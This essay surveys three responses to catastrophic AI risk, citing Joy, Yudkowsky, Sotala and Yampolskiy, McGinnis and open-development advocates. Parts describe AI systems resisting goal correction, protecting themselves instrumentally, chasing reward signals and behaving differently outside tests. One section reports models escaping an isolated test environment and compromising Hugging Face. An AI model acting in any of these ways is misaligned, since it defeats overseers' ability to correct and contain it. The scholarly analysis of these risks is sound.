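# Design AI to Be Safe, Keep It Open, or Ban It: Three Strategies Against Catastrophic Risk from AI

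## How the dispute began and what the three strategies are

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI will cause harm on the scale of civilisation, up to human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. People who take that risk seriously have disagreed for a quarter of a century about what to do about it. Some want engineers to build AI whose own goals are safe. Others want development to stay open and spread among many competitors, so that no single system or owner can dominate. A third group wants the law to forbid dangerous AI, or dangerous uses of it. Much of the later argument about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks, goes back to an April 2000 magazine essay in which a well-known computer engineer proposed abandoning some of the research.

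The engineer was Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn’t need us*, Joy (2000) wrote that he became uneasy in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or fuse with them. Joy had spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable and thought he had not come close. He doubted that engineers would do any better at managing the replacement of humans.

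### Joy's case for giving up research

Joy's argument begins with robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, by which he meant manufacturing at the level of single molecules. He discussed AI as part of robotics. He expected the computers of 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, enough for an intelligent robot and, soon afterwards, for one that makes improved copies of itself. In all three fields, copying worried him most. A bomb explodes only once, but a single engineered microbe or robot can become a great many. Joy had seen runaway copying on computer networks, where at worst it disables a machine or a service, but he thought that in the physical world it might destroy the biosphere.

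Joy then asked who would be able to do such things. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had usually required large programmes, so states held most of the power to destroy on that scale. With the new technologies, he wrote, "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected that small groups and even individuals would be able to cause it. Private companies were doing most of the work, for profit, and no government laboratory could keep the results secret as Los Alamos had.

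Joy considered other options before settling on relinquishment, his word for deliberately giving up the pursuit of a technology judged too dangerous. Moving into space would abandon most of humanity, and the danger might well follow the emigrants. The nanotechnologist Eric Drexler had suggested a defensive shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere. Joy objected that it could attack the biosphere as an autoimmune disease attacks the body, and he thought no shield would be ready in time. He was willing to extend relinquishment to "certain kinds of knowledge".

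Joy's hopeful example was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. The reasoning was that such weapons are hard to create but easy to copy, so a country that invents them helps arm its enemies. Treaties in 1972 and 1993 then prohibited biological and chemical weapons. Joy admitted that compliance would be much harder to check in his three fields, because inspectors must tell forbidden work from legitimate work, and commercial genetics or robotics gives off no radioactivity to measure. He wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, covering company laboratories and computer networks. New protections for trade secrets would make firms more willing to accept them. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice.

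Joy's plan is thin, since he does not say which AI research should stop or who would decide. He says the nuclear problem of 1945 was simpler, yet the attempt to solve it failed. The United Nations never adopted the Baruch Plan of 1946, which grew out of a proposal to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency. But Joy did explain clearly why somebody might want to stop a technology and not merely regulate its sale. Kurzweil, the philosopher Max More and the futurist Jamais Cascio replied to him, and their replies are part of the case for openness.

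### What each strategy asks for

In 2001 the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the name Friendly AI to advanced AI designed so that its own goals lead it to benefit people and not harm them. Researchers now mostly speak of alignment, the technical work of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. The strategy relies on researchers and frontier developers, the companies or state projects that train the most capable models of their time, to solve a research problem. Governments would mainly fund the work, as the legal scholar John McGinnis urged. For the strategy to work, someone has to find goals that stay acceptable when a very capable system pursues them, and do so before such a system exists. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) add in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* that nearly all powerful systems must be safe, or something must stop the unsafe ones from doing great damage,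 a condition they think people often forget.

Under open and competitive development, developers would share what they build, and governments would not restrict AI to a few licensed organizations. Companies, universities and volunteers would do the work, while states would contribute mainly by not interfering. Supporters hope that outsiders will find faults, that defenders will have the same tools as attackers, and that rival systems will keep one another in check. This assumes that defence can keep up with attack when both sides have equal access. It also assumes fairly gradual progress, since rivals could not check a system that was far ahead of them. And if AI systems are to police other AI systems, most of those doing the policing must themselves be safe, so the strategy needs at least part of what the friendly AI researchers are trying to achieve.

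A ban depends on legislatures and, because research can move abroad, eventually on every government that could host it. Lawmakers must define the forbidden system before anyone has built it, in terms that an inspector can apply. Inspectors must be able to find violators, and countries that don't join the ban must be too weak to matter or open to pressure. These are heavy demands, but unlike the other two strategies, a ban can work even if nobody ever learns how to make superintelligence safe. Some proposals would lift the ban once researchers have learned how to do so.

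### Three distinctions

A development ban forbids creating a class of AI system, such as superintelligence, whatever its purpose. A use ban forbids particular applications, such as letting software choose whom to shoot, and leaves the underlying technology legal. Joy's favourite precedent, the biological weapons treaty, looks more like a use ban when measured against biology as a whole. The sociologist James Hughes, whose objection Sotala and Yampolskiy report, pointed out that no country gave up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research when it gave up biological weapons. The treaty is therefore weak evidence that states would abandon a general field of research. Kurzweil's position is closer to the treaty, since he rejected broad relinquishment but accepted what he called "fine-grained relinquishment", a ban on some dangerous parts of a technology while general work continues.

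People also confuse open development with competitive development. Development is open when outsiders can obtain and study the product, and competitive when several independent developers are trying to outdo one another. A single international project could publish everything and have no rival, and rivals can keep everything secret. The older texts discuss open-source programs, while the current dispute is mostly about open weights, a trained model's parameters published so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Publication changes what outsiders can do, for good or ill, and the developer cannot recall the copies, whereas competition changes how developers behave. The economist James Miller, in an argument that Sotala and Yampolskiy retell, expected each developer in a crowded field to accept more danger because it would reason that someone else would otherwise do so first. That argument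 holds just as well if every developer keeps its work secret.

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to do harm and it works as that person wishes, while loss of control means that the system does harm nobody intended and people cannot stop it. Joy feared both and did not distinguish between them. Knowledge-enabled mass destruction is mostly misuse, but he also quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared humans to the South American marsupials that died out after better-equipped mammals arrived from the north. That danger does not require anyone to misuse AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention misuse but concentrate on systems that turn out to be harmful although their owners meant well. More resources and continued operation help with almost any goal, so a powerful system might take what people need to live even if it was only indifferent to them.

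The strategies cover these dangers unevenly. A system that faithfully carries out its user's intentions gives no protection against a user who wants to kill people, though friendly AI in Yudkowsky's original sense would refuse to help. Penalties for forbidden uses may deter people, but they cannot deter a runaway machine. A ban on development would remove both dangers if it held, but it would also prevent any good the forbidden systems might have done.

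### The first systematic comparison

Kaj Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit devoted to friendly AI, and Roman Yampolskiy at the University of Louisville. They circulated their survey in 2013 and published it in the journal *Physica Scripta* in 2015. It covers some three hundred works and sorts the proposals into actions by society, external constraints on the AI (such as confining it to an isolated computer) and safe internal design. The survey is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. Older texts often call this strong AI. AGI is a lower bar than superintelligence, so a ban on AGI would cover more research than a ban on superintelligence.

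Sotala and Yampolskiy do not consider relinquishment, or outlawing AGI, "a viable class of proposals". The environmental writer Bill McKibben had offered historical examples of relinquishment, among them China's retreat from seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's renunciation of firearms in the 1600s, and the Western decisions to drop the pesticide DDT and the ozone-destroying gases called CFCs. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, but AGI probably has none. Sotala and Yampolskiy know of no general, multi-use technology that humanity has given up for good.

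That verdict depends largely on the words "for good." Japan's renunciation of firearms did not last, but a ban on AI would only need to last until researchers solved the safety problem, so the historical record is weaker evidence against a temporary ban than against a permanent one. Sotala and Yampolskiy also report a point from the essayist Gwern Branwen that weakens Joy's claim about knowledge alone. Progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive chip factories, which governments could regulate and nobody could build in secret. But Anthony Berglas, who had proposed destroying powerful processors and outlawing new ones, told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed such restrictions could work.

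Sotala and Yampolskiy reject prohibition when they discuss it on its own, but they are "generally supportive" of regulating research, because they consider an arms race towards AGI one of the worst possible outcomes and because states have successfully put many technologies under international rules. They do not know which form of regulation would work best. Nobody has a clear line between AGI and ordinary AI, a single uncooperative country might be enough for a catastrophe, and developers who think the fears are overblown may obey only the letter of the law. Some of the proposals they class as regulation also include bans. Yampolskiy had himself proposed review boards with the power to restrict AGI projects or ban them completely, and Grant Wilson wanted a treaty under which states would temporarily prohibit research once experts agreed that there was reasonable concern.

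Sotala and Yampolskiy mainly support funding research into safe AGI. Among the internal designs, they put most hope in value learning. Designers give the system many hypotheses about what people want, each with a probability, and the system looks for the one that best fits human preferences and acts on it. This avoids having to list human values, which they think are too complex to specify. The difficulties are serious. People's wants change and conflict, and people also have wants about their wants, like an addict who wishes he did not crave the drug. The system would also have to behave safely before it had learned what safe behaviour was. They write that value learning would be the most reliable approach "if it could be made to work". They have a low opinion of simply rewarding a system for good behaviour, since it may behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

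Sotala and Yampolskiy based this ranking on argument and analogy, as there was no AGI to test, and one of them worked for an institute with a stake in the winning answer. The ranking is also incomplete because they don't assess openness separately and only mention the plan of the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Joel Pitt for open-source AGI. Their list of conditions is more useful than the ranking, and several of the conditions apply to more than one strategy. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal, differential technological development, is to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones so that protection arrives first. Even this is difficult because nobody knows for certain which technologies are which. Improving communication networks, for instance, might help a dangerous AI to spread or might make the networks harder to attack.

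### Why the question is now practical

Goertzel and Pitt expected governments to regulate only after an "AGI Sputnik", an achievement that would make the prospect of AGI plain to everyone. But a series of escapes by AI models prompted action in Congress in 2026. In late July, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties cited such incidents when they asked their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills. On 23 September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative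 Greg Casar presented a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligence but is unlikely to pass.

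## Friendly AI: the case for a technical solution

Joy wanted researchers to abandon work whose products might escape human control. A year after his essay, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) argued at book length that they should continue and build safety into the machine. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He offered "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity" as part of a rough summary of friendliness, and admitted that it would mean something only to a human reader. He wrote mainly about how to structure a mind so that it would stay friendly as it grew more intelligent.

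Yudkowsky began by ruling out some easier approaches. A design must not depend on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, because an AI that keeps improving will outgrow both. It must not depend on restraining the AI by force either. That leaves only the AI's own goals to protect people. As Yudkowsky put it, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost."

### Why an AI need not be selfish

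Yudkowsky thought an AI would put itself first only if its programmers built that in. In his view, people assume that any intelligent being will be selfish because they generalise from creatures that evolved. Natural selection works mainly on individuals, so it favoured animals whose goals centre on themselves. Even their kindness to relatives and trading partners spread because it helped spread their genes. An AI designed by programmers has no such history. Building a friendly AI would therefore be quite different from enslaving a selfish one, which Yudkowsky considered hopeless if the AI could rewrite itself.

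Yudkowsky's test case was retaliation. An AI might work out that retaliating sometimes serves its goals, and people who argued with him expected it then to make retaliation an instinct, since instincts are faster. He replied that the instinct would save perhaps a millisecond but would also make the AI retaliate when doing so damaged its goals, so an AI that cared about those goals would not adopt it.

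But an AI can protect itself without caring about itself, because staying in operation and gathering resources help with almost any goal, as Sotala and Yampolskiy later pointed out. Yudkowsky accepted that many of an AI's plans would include protecting its own parts, and he expected a friendly AI to stop wherever this began to harm people. But it would stop only if its goals were right to begin with. An AI with a slightly mistaken goal would defend that goal just as firmly, without being selfish. The argument from evolution removes one reason to expect hostile machines, but it leaves safety entirely dependent on the choice of goals.

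### Goals that the programmers can correct

Programmers are unlikely to choose an AI's goals perfectly the first time, so the AI has to accept corrections. Yudkowsky used a simple example to show why an ordinary goal-seeking system would resist them. Suppose the system has three final goals and the programmers want to delete one. The system evaluates the change by its current goals, so it blocks the change because its future self would otherwise work for only two of the three.

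Intermediate goals do not cause this trouble. A driver who hears that the road to the airport is closed willingly gives up that road, because she only wanted it as a way to get there. Yudkowsky wanted final goals to work similarly. In what he called external reference semantics, the AI treats its current goals as a best guess about something outside itself, what friendliness really is, and treats the programmers' statements as evidence about it. Such an AI has no reason to block a correction, because the correction helps it improve its guess.

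He worked through an example with 100,000 possible cases. The AI begins 90% confident that a particular action is friendly. It expects the programmers to make few mistakes and to speak up more reliably about bad actions than about good ones.

| Programmers' reaction | Cases where the action is friendly | Cases where it is unfriendly | AI's new confidence that it is friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| They call it friendly | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% |
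| They call it unfriendly | 9 | 9,000 | 0.10% |
| They make no comment | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% |

The last column is each row's number of friendly cases divided by the row's total. One remark from the programmers is almost enough to decide the answer, even when initial confidence in the opposite is strong. Their silence counts as mild approval. Yudkowsky called this an unintended consequence, and it could be harmful, because programmers are also silent when they have failed to notice a problem.

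An AI needs more than uncertainty about its goals to be safe, as Yudkowsky illustrated with a comic series of hypothetical failures. A programmer tells an AI to love its parents, and it decides to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. If its goals are fixed, it ignores his protests. If he adds a higher goal of satisfying him, it plans to rewire his brain to make him satisfied. If it treats his words as evidence about its goals, it accepts the correction, but only after it has transformed the American Midwest. It asks him before acting only if it has also practised on hard cases and learned that a ten-second delay does far less harm than ruining a continent.

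Yudkowsky knew of further weaknesses in his design. If some signal can raise or lower the AI's confidence in a goal, a badly built AI may pursue the signal instead of the goal. The AI also believes that the programmers understand friendliness because the programmers told it so. He called this circularity "both irreducible and real" but did not think it fatal. Nobody had built such a system and tested whether it stayed willing to be corrected while it rewrote its own code.

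### Why he wanted friendly AI early

Yudkowsky's views on policy started from trends in computer hardware. In March 2001 a single chip performed about a billion operations per second, and the figure was doubling every couple of years. More computing power lets less brilliant researchers build AI, because brute force can replace some of the insight. But friendliness depends on understanding, so he saw no reason why more computing power would make it easier. Anyone who builds AI while hardware is barely sufficient will have to be exceptionally able, and will probably manage friendliness too. Later, "any good hacker" might be able to build AI, and with enough hardware in the world somebody might create it by accident. Yudkowsky concluded that friendly AI should arrive shortly after AI first becomes feasible, and that delaying the research would not make friendliness easier.

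This argument is weaker if theory improves during the delay. Inventing a theory of friendliness may take the same genius whatever the hardware, but later researchers can learn a theory that others have invented. Yudkowsky expected to improve his own theory with time and experience. Whether extra years help depends on how fast theory improves compared with hardware, and he gave no estimate of how fast theory would improve.

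Yudkowsky expected even a project in a great hurry to spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it friendly. If so, a careful team would lose little time to a careless one, and differences in money or talent would matter far more. He presented this as a prediction of his theory and gave no measurements to support it.

He also described a case in which his estimate would fail. With a great surplus of computing power, developers could breed AI by directed evolution, generating many programs and keeping the most successful, instead of designing it piece by piece. Friendliness would then be harder to achieve and could take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in those circumstances, "but not a hundred." Today's frontier developers do not breed programs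 in quite this way, but they use enormous amounts of computing power to train systems whose behaviour nobody writes line by line. That is closer to his exception than to the hand-designed AI he thought likely, so his estimate may not apply.

### Why he rejected bans and regulation

In the policy chapter, Yudkowsky marked regulation and relinquishment with minus signs and what he called "selective support" with a plus sign. His first objection to relinquishment was psychological. He argued that people who hear of a terrible danger want to run from it, and may put themselves in greater danger by doing so.

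He illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose a plan to avoid AI has a 5% chance of removing the danger entirely and a 95% chance of leaving humanity with a 90% risk of catastrophe. The total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. The alternative is sure to leave a 20% risk, which is less than a quarter as large, but the first plan may seem more attractive because only it offers a chance of complete safety.

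This result depends on the numbers. With the same 90% and 20%, the plan to avoid AI would be the better choice if its chance of success were above about 78%. The gap between 90% and 20% matters even more. If a failed attempt left the danger at 20%, a 5% chance of success would be enough to justify trying, because the total danger would fall to 19%. So Yudkowsky needs to show that a failed attempt to stop AI makes it considerably more dangerous.

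Yudkowsky opposed a ban mostly because of who would be left working on AI. Joy had written that "we" must relinquish these technologies, and Yudkowsky answered that no such "we" exists. The United States and most other countries might forbid AI, but computers would keep improving, bringing AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then small factions, and finally a lone hacker in a basement. He suggested that supporters of relinquishment first try getting rid of nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses. A ban would also drive projects out of public view and stop academics from spreading what they knew about friendliness, so the leading project would probably belong to people who cared less about it. These effects are plausible if some groups evade the ban, but they would be much weaker if it also held back hardware, which Yudkowsky thought no government could do.

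Yudkowsky objected to regulation because he expected legislators to choose the wrong rules. Nearly every proposal he had heard called for some "unbreakable" restraint, like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws for robots, and he feared that lawmakers would see an AI's willingness to revise its goals as a loophole to close. Even a law based on a correct theory would be hard to enforce. An inspector could check whether the code contained a certain feature, but not whether the programmers had deceived themselves when they explained to the machine what friendliness is. He compared such a law to one requiring modular code, which is divided into well-separated parts. A programmer who doesn't understand the idea will write code that only looks modular.

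He admitted that a review board could still do some good if at least one of the leading projects were less competent than the board. He preferred to trust the process that puts the brightest researchers in the lead. But he had also written that funding may come to matter more than brilliance as hardware improves. If so, the leaders may not be the people who best understand safety, and his case for leaving them alone is much weaker.

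Selective support means choosing the technology one would like to see first and helping to develop it. Its great practical advantage is that even small contributions help. A law has no effect until its supporters can pass it, whereas one donor or one convinced researcher makes some difference immediately. Yudkowsky recommended giving to independent projects or to his own institute, which stood to benefit from that advice, but the point about small contributions holds whoever receives them.

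### How many people must cooperate

Five years later Yudkowsky (2006) drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book that Oxford University Press published in 2008. He sorted strategies by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most people in a large body, such as a legislature or a research field, to cooperate. A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent and money.

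Yudkowsky thought a local strategy was usually the most realistic, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but changing world politics is much harder. Speeding up a good technology takes only a local effort, slowing down a bad one generally takes a majority, and halting one tends to take everybody. This objection to Joy is more careful than the one Yudkowsky made in 2001, and it leaves room for a slowdown, although he was not optimistic about that either.

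Which strategy can work depends on facts about AI that nobody can choose. If no single system can do catastrophic damage, and friendly systems can protect people from the few bad ones, it is enough for most developers to be careful. Yudkowsky thought law could be of some use in this case, since it would not have to prevent every mistake. A statute might require researchers to report publicly how they make their systems friendly, or penalise them when their systems cause damage.

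Yudkowsky thought a sudden jump in AI capability more probable than gradual progress, though he gave no narrow estimate of the odds. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, recounts the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 suggestion that machines would one day be clever enough to make themselves cleverer, and would then keep finding further improvements. If that happens quickly, the first system to reach that threshold may determine everything that follows. Developers would have to get friendliness right only once, but they would have to do it on the first attempt and before anyone less careful reached the threshold. Yudkowsky argued that preparing for a sudden jump would still be useful if progress turned out to be gradual, while a plan that relied on gradual progress would fail disastrously if the jump came.

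In a third situation, a single bad AI could destroy humanity despite the efforts of friendly ones, and no AI could stop people from building more. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. He thought this situation unlikely and had no solution to offer if it were true. He also argued that AIs built never to grow beyond a fixed ability do not help unless they are strong enough to stop AIs without such a limit.

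Yudkowsky also worried more about failure in the chapter than in the 2001 book. He compared hopeful AI researchers to alchemists, who expected a recipe to produce gold without being able to say why it should. He wrote that not knowing how to build a friendly AI is survivable as long as the builders know that they don't know. In his 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he admitted that even after he took up friendly AI, he had not emotionally believed that it could fail.

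### Putting protection first

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, Bostrom generalized the idea of choosing the order in which technologies are developed. He thought people probably could not prevent a feasible technology with large commercial value, but could influence how soon it came compared with others, so he proposed differential technological development. Yudkowsky's policy chapter drew on Bostrom's list of risks, in which "badly programmed superintelligence" was fourth among eleven sudden disasters.

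Bostrom's proposal allows both selective support, which speeds development up, and deliberate slowing. Yudkowsky left out slowing because it takes political power and because he expected attempts at it to backfire. Since Bostrom's version allows it, people who want a temporary ban on superintelligence can also appeal to his proposal.

Yudkowsky applied the idea to AI and nanotechnology by asking how each would affect the other. A friendly AI could help people defend themselves against dangerous nanotechnology, whereas the tiny, immensely powerful computers built with nanotechnology would make AI easier to build but no friendlier. He therefore wanted friendly AI to come first. He doubted the plan, popular among nanotechnologists, to develop shields before weapons, because guns came centuries before bulletproof vests and no shield yet stops a nuclear explosion.

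The protective technology, however, is nearly the same as the dangerous one. A team that sets out to build the first friendly AI has to learn how to build AI, and what it learns will help rivals who don't try to make theirs friendly. Research only on an AI's goals and how to correct it fits Bostrom's rule fairly well, but a full project to build the machine fits only if the team can stay ahead of its rivals or keep its methods secret.

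### McGinnis's case for public money

The Singularity Institute favored private effort and mostly wanted governments to stay out. McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, accepted much of its reasoning but disagreed about the government's role. In *Accelerating AI*, McGinnis (2010) argued that the United States should fund friendly AI rather than prohibit AI or regulate it heavily.

McGinnis first considered bans. Computing power brings military advantage, so no country is likely to give it up alone, and if the United States did, hostile states would have more reason to keep developing it. A ban would therefore require a treaty, which McGinnis thought would face the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, with Iran and North Korea as his examples, and would be even harder to verify. He also doubted that Joy's proposed oath for scientists would work. Many would refuse to swear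 it because they did not share Joy's fears, and governments and private employers would tempt or push others into breaking it. Even a sincere scientist could not know which discovery would eventually lead to dangerous AI.

Like Yudkowsky, McGinnis thought people were wrong to assume that machines would have the ambitions of evolved animals. He allowed that researchers might create AI through a tournament in which programs advance by defeating one another, or that a will to power might emerge unexpectedly from some line of research. But he thought the main problem would be a machine that did not care about people, and that indifference "is much more easily cured" than malice because programmers can make the system weigh human values in its decisions.

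McGinnis's argument is weakest where he claims that programmers can supply the values an indifferent AI lacks. Indifference may be easier to correct than malice, but it may still be very hard to correct. He cited *Creating Friendly AI* for the claim, yet that book is largely a catalogue of ways programmers might fail. He did say that such programming was not guaranteed and that the important thing would be to ensure it happened.

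McGinnis argued against having the government write and enforce a standard for friendly AI, because officials do not know enough to list the requirements or even describe the finished product clearly. He doubted that a prize would work for the same reason, since its sponsor must be able to say what would win it. He preferred to fund research the way the National Institutes of Health fund medical research. Panels of computer and cognitive scientists would compare proposals and choose those that both advanced AI and included suitable safeguards. The programme would start small and grow once it had shown results.

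Grants are a sensible way to pay for work whose goal nobody can define, and grant panels can change their minds more easily than legislatures. Still, somebody would eventually have to judge whether the programme had made AI friendlier, which requires part of the definition McGinnis said was missing. He also wanted every project to advance AI. This is risky from the standpoint of differential technological development, because a grant that produces more capability than safety may bring the danger sooner.

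Finally, McGinnis expected the funding to give friendly AI a head start. If friendly systems stayed ahead in computing power, they could help find ways to contain unfriendly ones. He wrote that AI might turn out friendly but that nothing guaranteed it, so he wanted government to do more than the Singularity Institute did, whose position he took to be that government should not intervene. His other reasons for public support included a favourable view of battlefield robots and the hope that AI would help society foresee other dangers.

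A head start in building safe AI protects people only if someone uses it to stop others from building unsafe AI. The forum post *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety* argues that people are safe only if nobody can ever build a powerful AI with bad goals. Yudkowsky had proposed a "pivotal act," in which the first safe AI prevents this by doing something drastic, such as melting all the specialised processors that AI runs on. Since AI developers do not appear to be planning such an act, the post concludes that worldwide regulation of hardware and data must prevent unsafe AI instead. A friendly AI that prevented all others would in effect be enforcing a development ban itself, so this version of the technical strategy still depends on stopping other developers.

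McGinnis was comfortable with an American lead because he trusted the United States and other advanced industrial countries to take the dangers seriously. Countries that do not share this trust might see the same programme as a reason to speed up their own AI development.

### Smiling faces, and whose values count

McGinnis's claim that programmers can cure indifference was already disputed when he made it. In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had proposed that machines should learn to recognise happiness from people's faces and voices, and that designers should reward the machines when people are happy. Yudkowsky used the proposal in his chapter as an example of technical failure. He suggested that a superintelligence trained to value smiling faces might fill the galaxy with microscopic pictures of them.

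In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of caring more about drama than truth. He argued that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework in which a system learns to act in ways that earn rewards, with one particular kind of neural network. Even that kind, he said, could learn to tell a tiny drawing from a human face. Hibbard also thought Yudkowsky's example contradicted itself, because it assumes an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face.

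Hibbard was right that training could correct this confusion. His charge of contradiction is less convincing, because a system's ability to tell two things apart does not determine which it will pursue. If its reward comes from a detector that also responds to drawings, a very capable system could know that drawings are not people and still produce them. The harder problem is that designers can only train away the confusions they think of. Yudkowsky feared systems that behave well in familiar conditions and go wrong when conditions change, as they would once a system was powerful enough to rearrange the galaxy.

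Even if the detector were perfect, someone would still have to decide whose happiness it measures, how to weigh one person's against another's, and whether happiness is the right thing to increase. These are political questions, and a local strategy makes them more pressing because its main appeal is that a small group can carry it out without asking anyone else. A design that works as intended could therefore still impose its builders' values on everyone else.

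As early as 2001, Yudkowsky wrote that an ideal friendly AI would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what was right, and that programmers should not decide what kind of society it helped create. He hoped people's moral views would agree more closely once an AI had removed the factual mistakes and faulty reasoning from them.

Yudkowsky (2004) gave a fuller answer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which revised the part of his theory about what a friendly AI should try to do. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had grown up further together. For example, someone who demands a medicine without knowing that it is poisonous does not, in this sense, want it. The AI would act where these improved wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. Yudkowsky hoped that drawing on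 everybody's wishes would also give people less reason to fight over who programmed the first AI.

The proposal makes it harder for programmers to write their own opinions into the machine, but they keep a good deal of power because they choose whose minds the AI consults, what counts as knowing more or being a better person, and how much agreement is enough. Different choices might give very different results. Informed people might still disagree about the most important things, which would leave the AI little to act on. The people affected could not easily check the answer, since it would describe what they would want after changes they had not undergone. An elected government might supervise the programmers' choices, but then the technical strategy would need the politics that Yudkowsky hoped to avoid.

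### From friendly AI to alignment

By 2013 the institute had moved from designing a complete friendly mind to defining separate problems that other researchers could work on. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be dealing with friendliness on its own, so the institute's mission was to "just go do it." The institute planned to bring together people who could map the theoretical problems and to find money for them, and Yudkowsky's next task was to describe a set of open problems as quickly as possible. Researchers at universities and AI companies took up related questions under the name of alignment, often with a narrower aim than Yudkowsky's. He had imagined programmers writing a goal system whose parts they understood, but developers now train large neural networks and then use human judgements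 of the networks' answers to adjust their behaviour. This method is closer to Hibbard's learned rewards than to the architecture of 2001. Alignment researchers still study whether a system will accept correction, and whether it has learned the intended goal or only a signal that accompanied it in training. Yudkowsky eventually lost confidence that they would finish in time and began to call for a ban.

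## Open and competitive development: the case for many developers

Yudkowsky at first wanted one exceptionally able team to build friendly AI before anyone careless built the other kind. Other critics of Joy distrusted small teams as much as they distrusted bans. Their writings contain five separate ideas about how open and competitive development might keep people safe:

- Defenders get the same tools as attackers.
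- A large number of people find the flaws.
- Buyers refuse harmful products.
- Rival systems check one another.
- No company or state holds the technology alone.

Supporters often use several of these at once, but each makes its own assumptions, and some could fail while others hold.

### Defenders with the same tools as attackers

Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, shared most of Joy's fears and had helped alert Joy to the dangers, but he objected to abandoning whole fields. He argued that nanotechnology comes from a drive across all of industry to make things smaller, so there is no single programme to stop. Like Yudkowsky, he expected a broad ban to drive the work underground, where it would be done by worse people, such as terrorists. Besides fine-grained relinquishment, he accepted oversight by regulators and even computer-assisted surveillance by the police.

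Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defence can work. When they first appeared, people feared that they would destroy computer networks. Instead an "immune system" developed against them, and Kurzweil put the damage at well under a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. He expected the objection that computer viruses don't kill anyone, and replied that this strengthened his case. Because viruses are rarely deadly, he argued, more people are willing to release them and everyone else is fairly relaxed about stopping them. People would respond far more intensely to something that could kill on a large scale.

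The comparison is less reassuring than the percentage suggests. Antivirus companies have often discovered a new virus only after it infected computers, which is tolerable because people can repair or replace a computer. Nobody can recover from a catastrophe that kills everyone, however small the average loss from earlier attacks. Kurzweil's argument covers catastrophic risk only if defenders succeed the first time, and greater effort does not guarantee that.

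The philosopher Max More made a similar argument about who would keep the technology. In Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he put the chances of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. He thought partial relinquishment would disarm responsible people and leave the power with those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He wanted open societies to speed up their research to prepare defences against attacks and accidents elsewhere, including ways of limiting a runaway superintelligence.

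More's argument supports keeping open societies ahead, which is different from open publication. If those societies publish everything they learn, the people he feared will learn it too. Someone who favours publication therefore has to believe that defenders will be safe even when they are only level with attackers.

### Many people looking for flaws

Jamais Cascio, who had debated Joy in April 2000, did believe that. In *Open the Future*, Cascio (2004) turned Joy's phrase about knowledge-enabled technologies against him, arguing that if knowledge is enough to use these technologies for harm, it is also enough to build the defences. He argued that people who wish to do harm will get hold of them whatever the restrictions, so it is more useful to ask how many others understand them well enough to respond.

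Cascio took free software, whose source code anyone may read, as his model. He thought that many programmers who cared about reliability wrote programs that were harder to attack than those of a company worried about market share, liability and trade secrets. He also gave an example from biological defence. In 2003 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it was upgrading its air-quality stations to detect certain germs that terrorists might use. The computing needed for the analysis limited both the number of monitors and the variety of germs they could detect. Cascio proposed sending the data to millions of home computers instead. Any biologist with spare time could then download the data on a confirmed threat and start work on a countermeasure.

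This works only if enough outsiders have the skill and motive to look for flaws, and if a repair reaches people before an attacker exploits the flaw. Free software has a fair chance of meeting these conditions, since a user can install a corrected version in minutes. A vaccine takes much longer to reach people, even if its recipe is public. Neural networks raise further difficulties that Cascio did not have to consider. Outsiders can run and test a published model, but its billions of numbers are harder to understand than well-written source code, and the developer cannot repair copies that other people have already downloaded.

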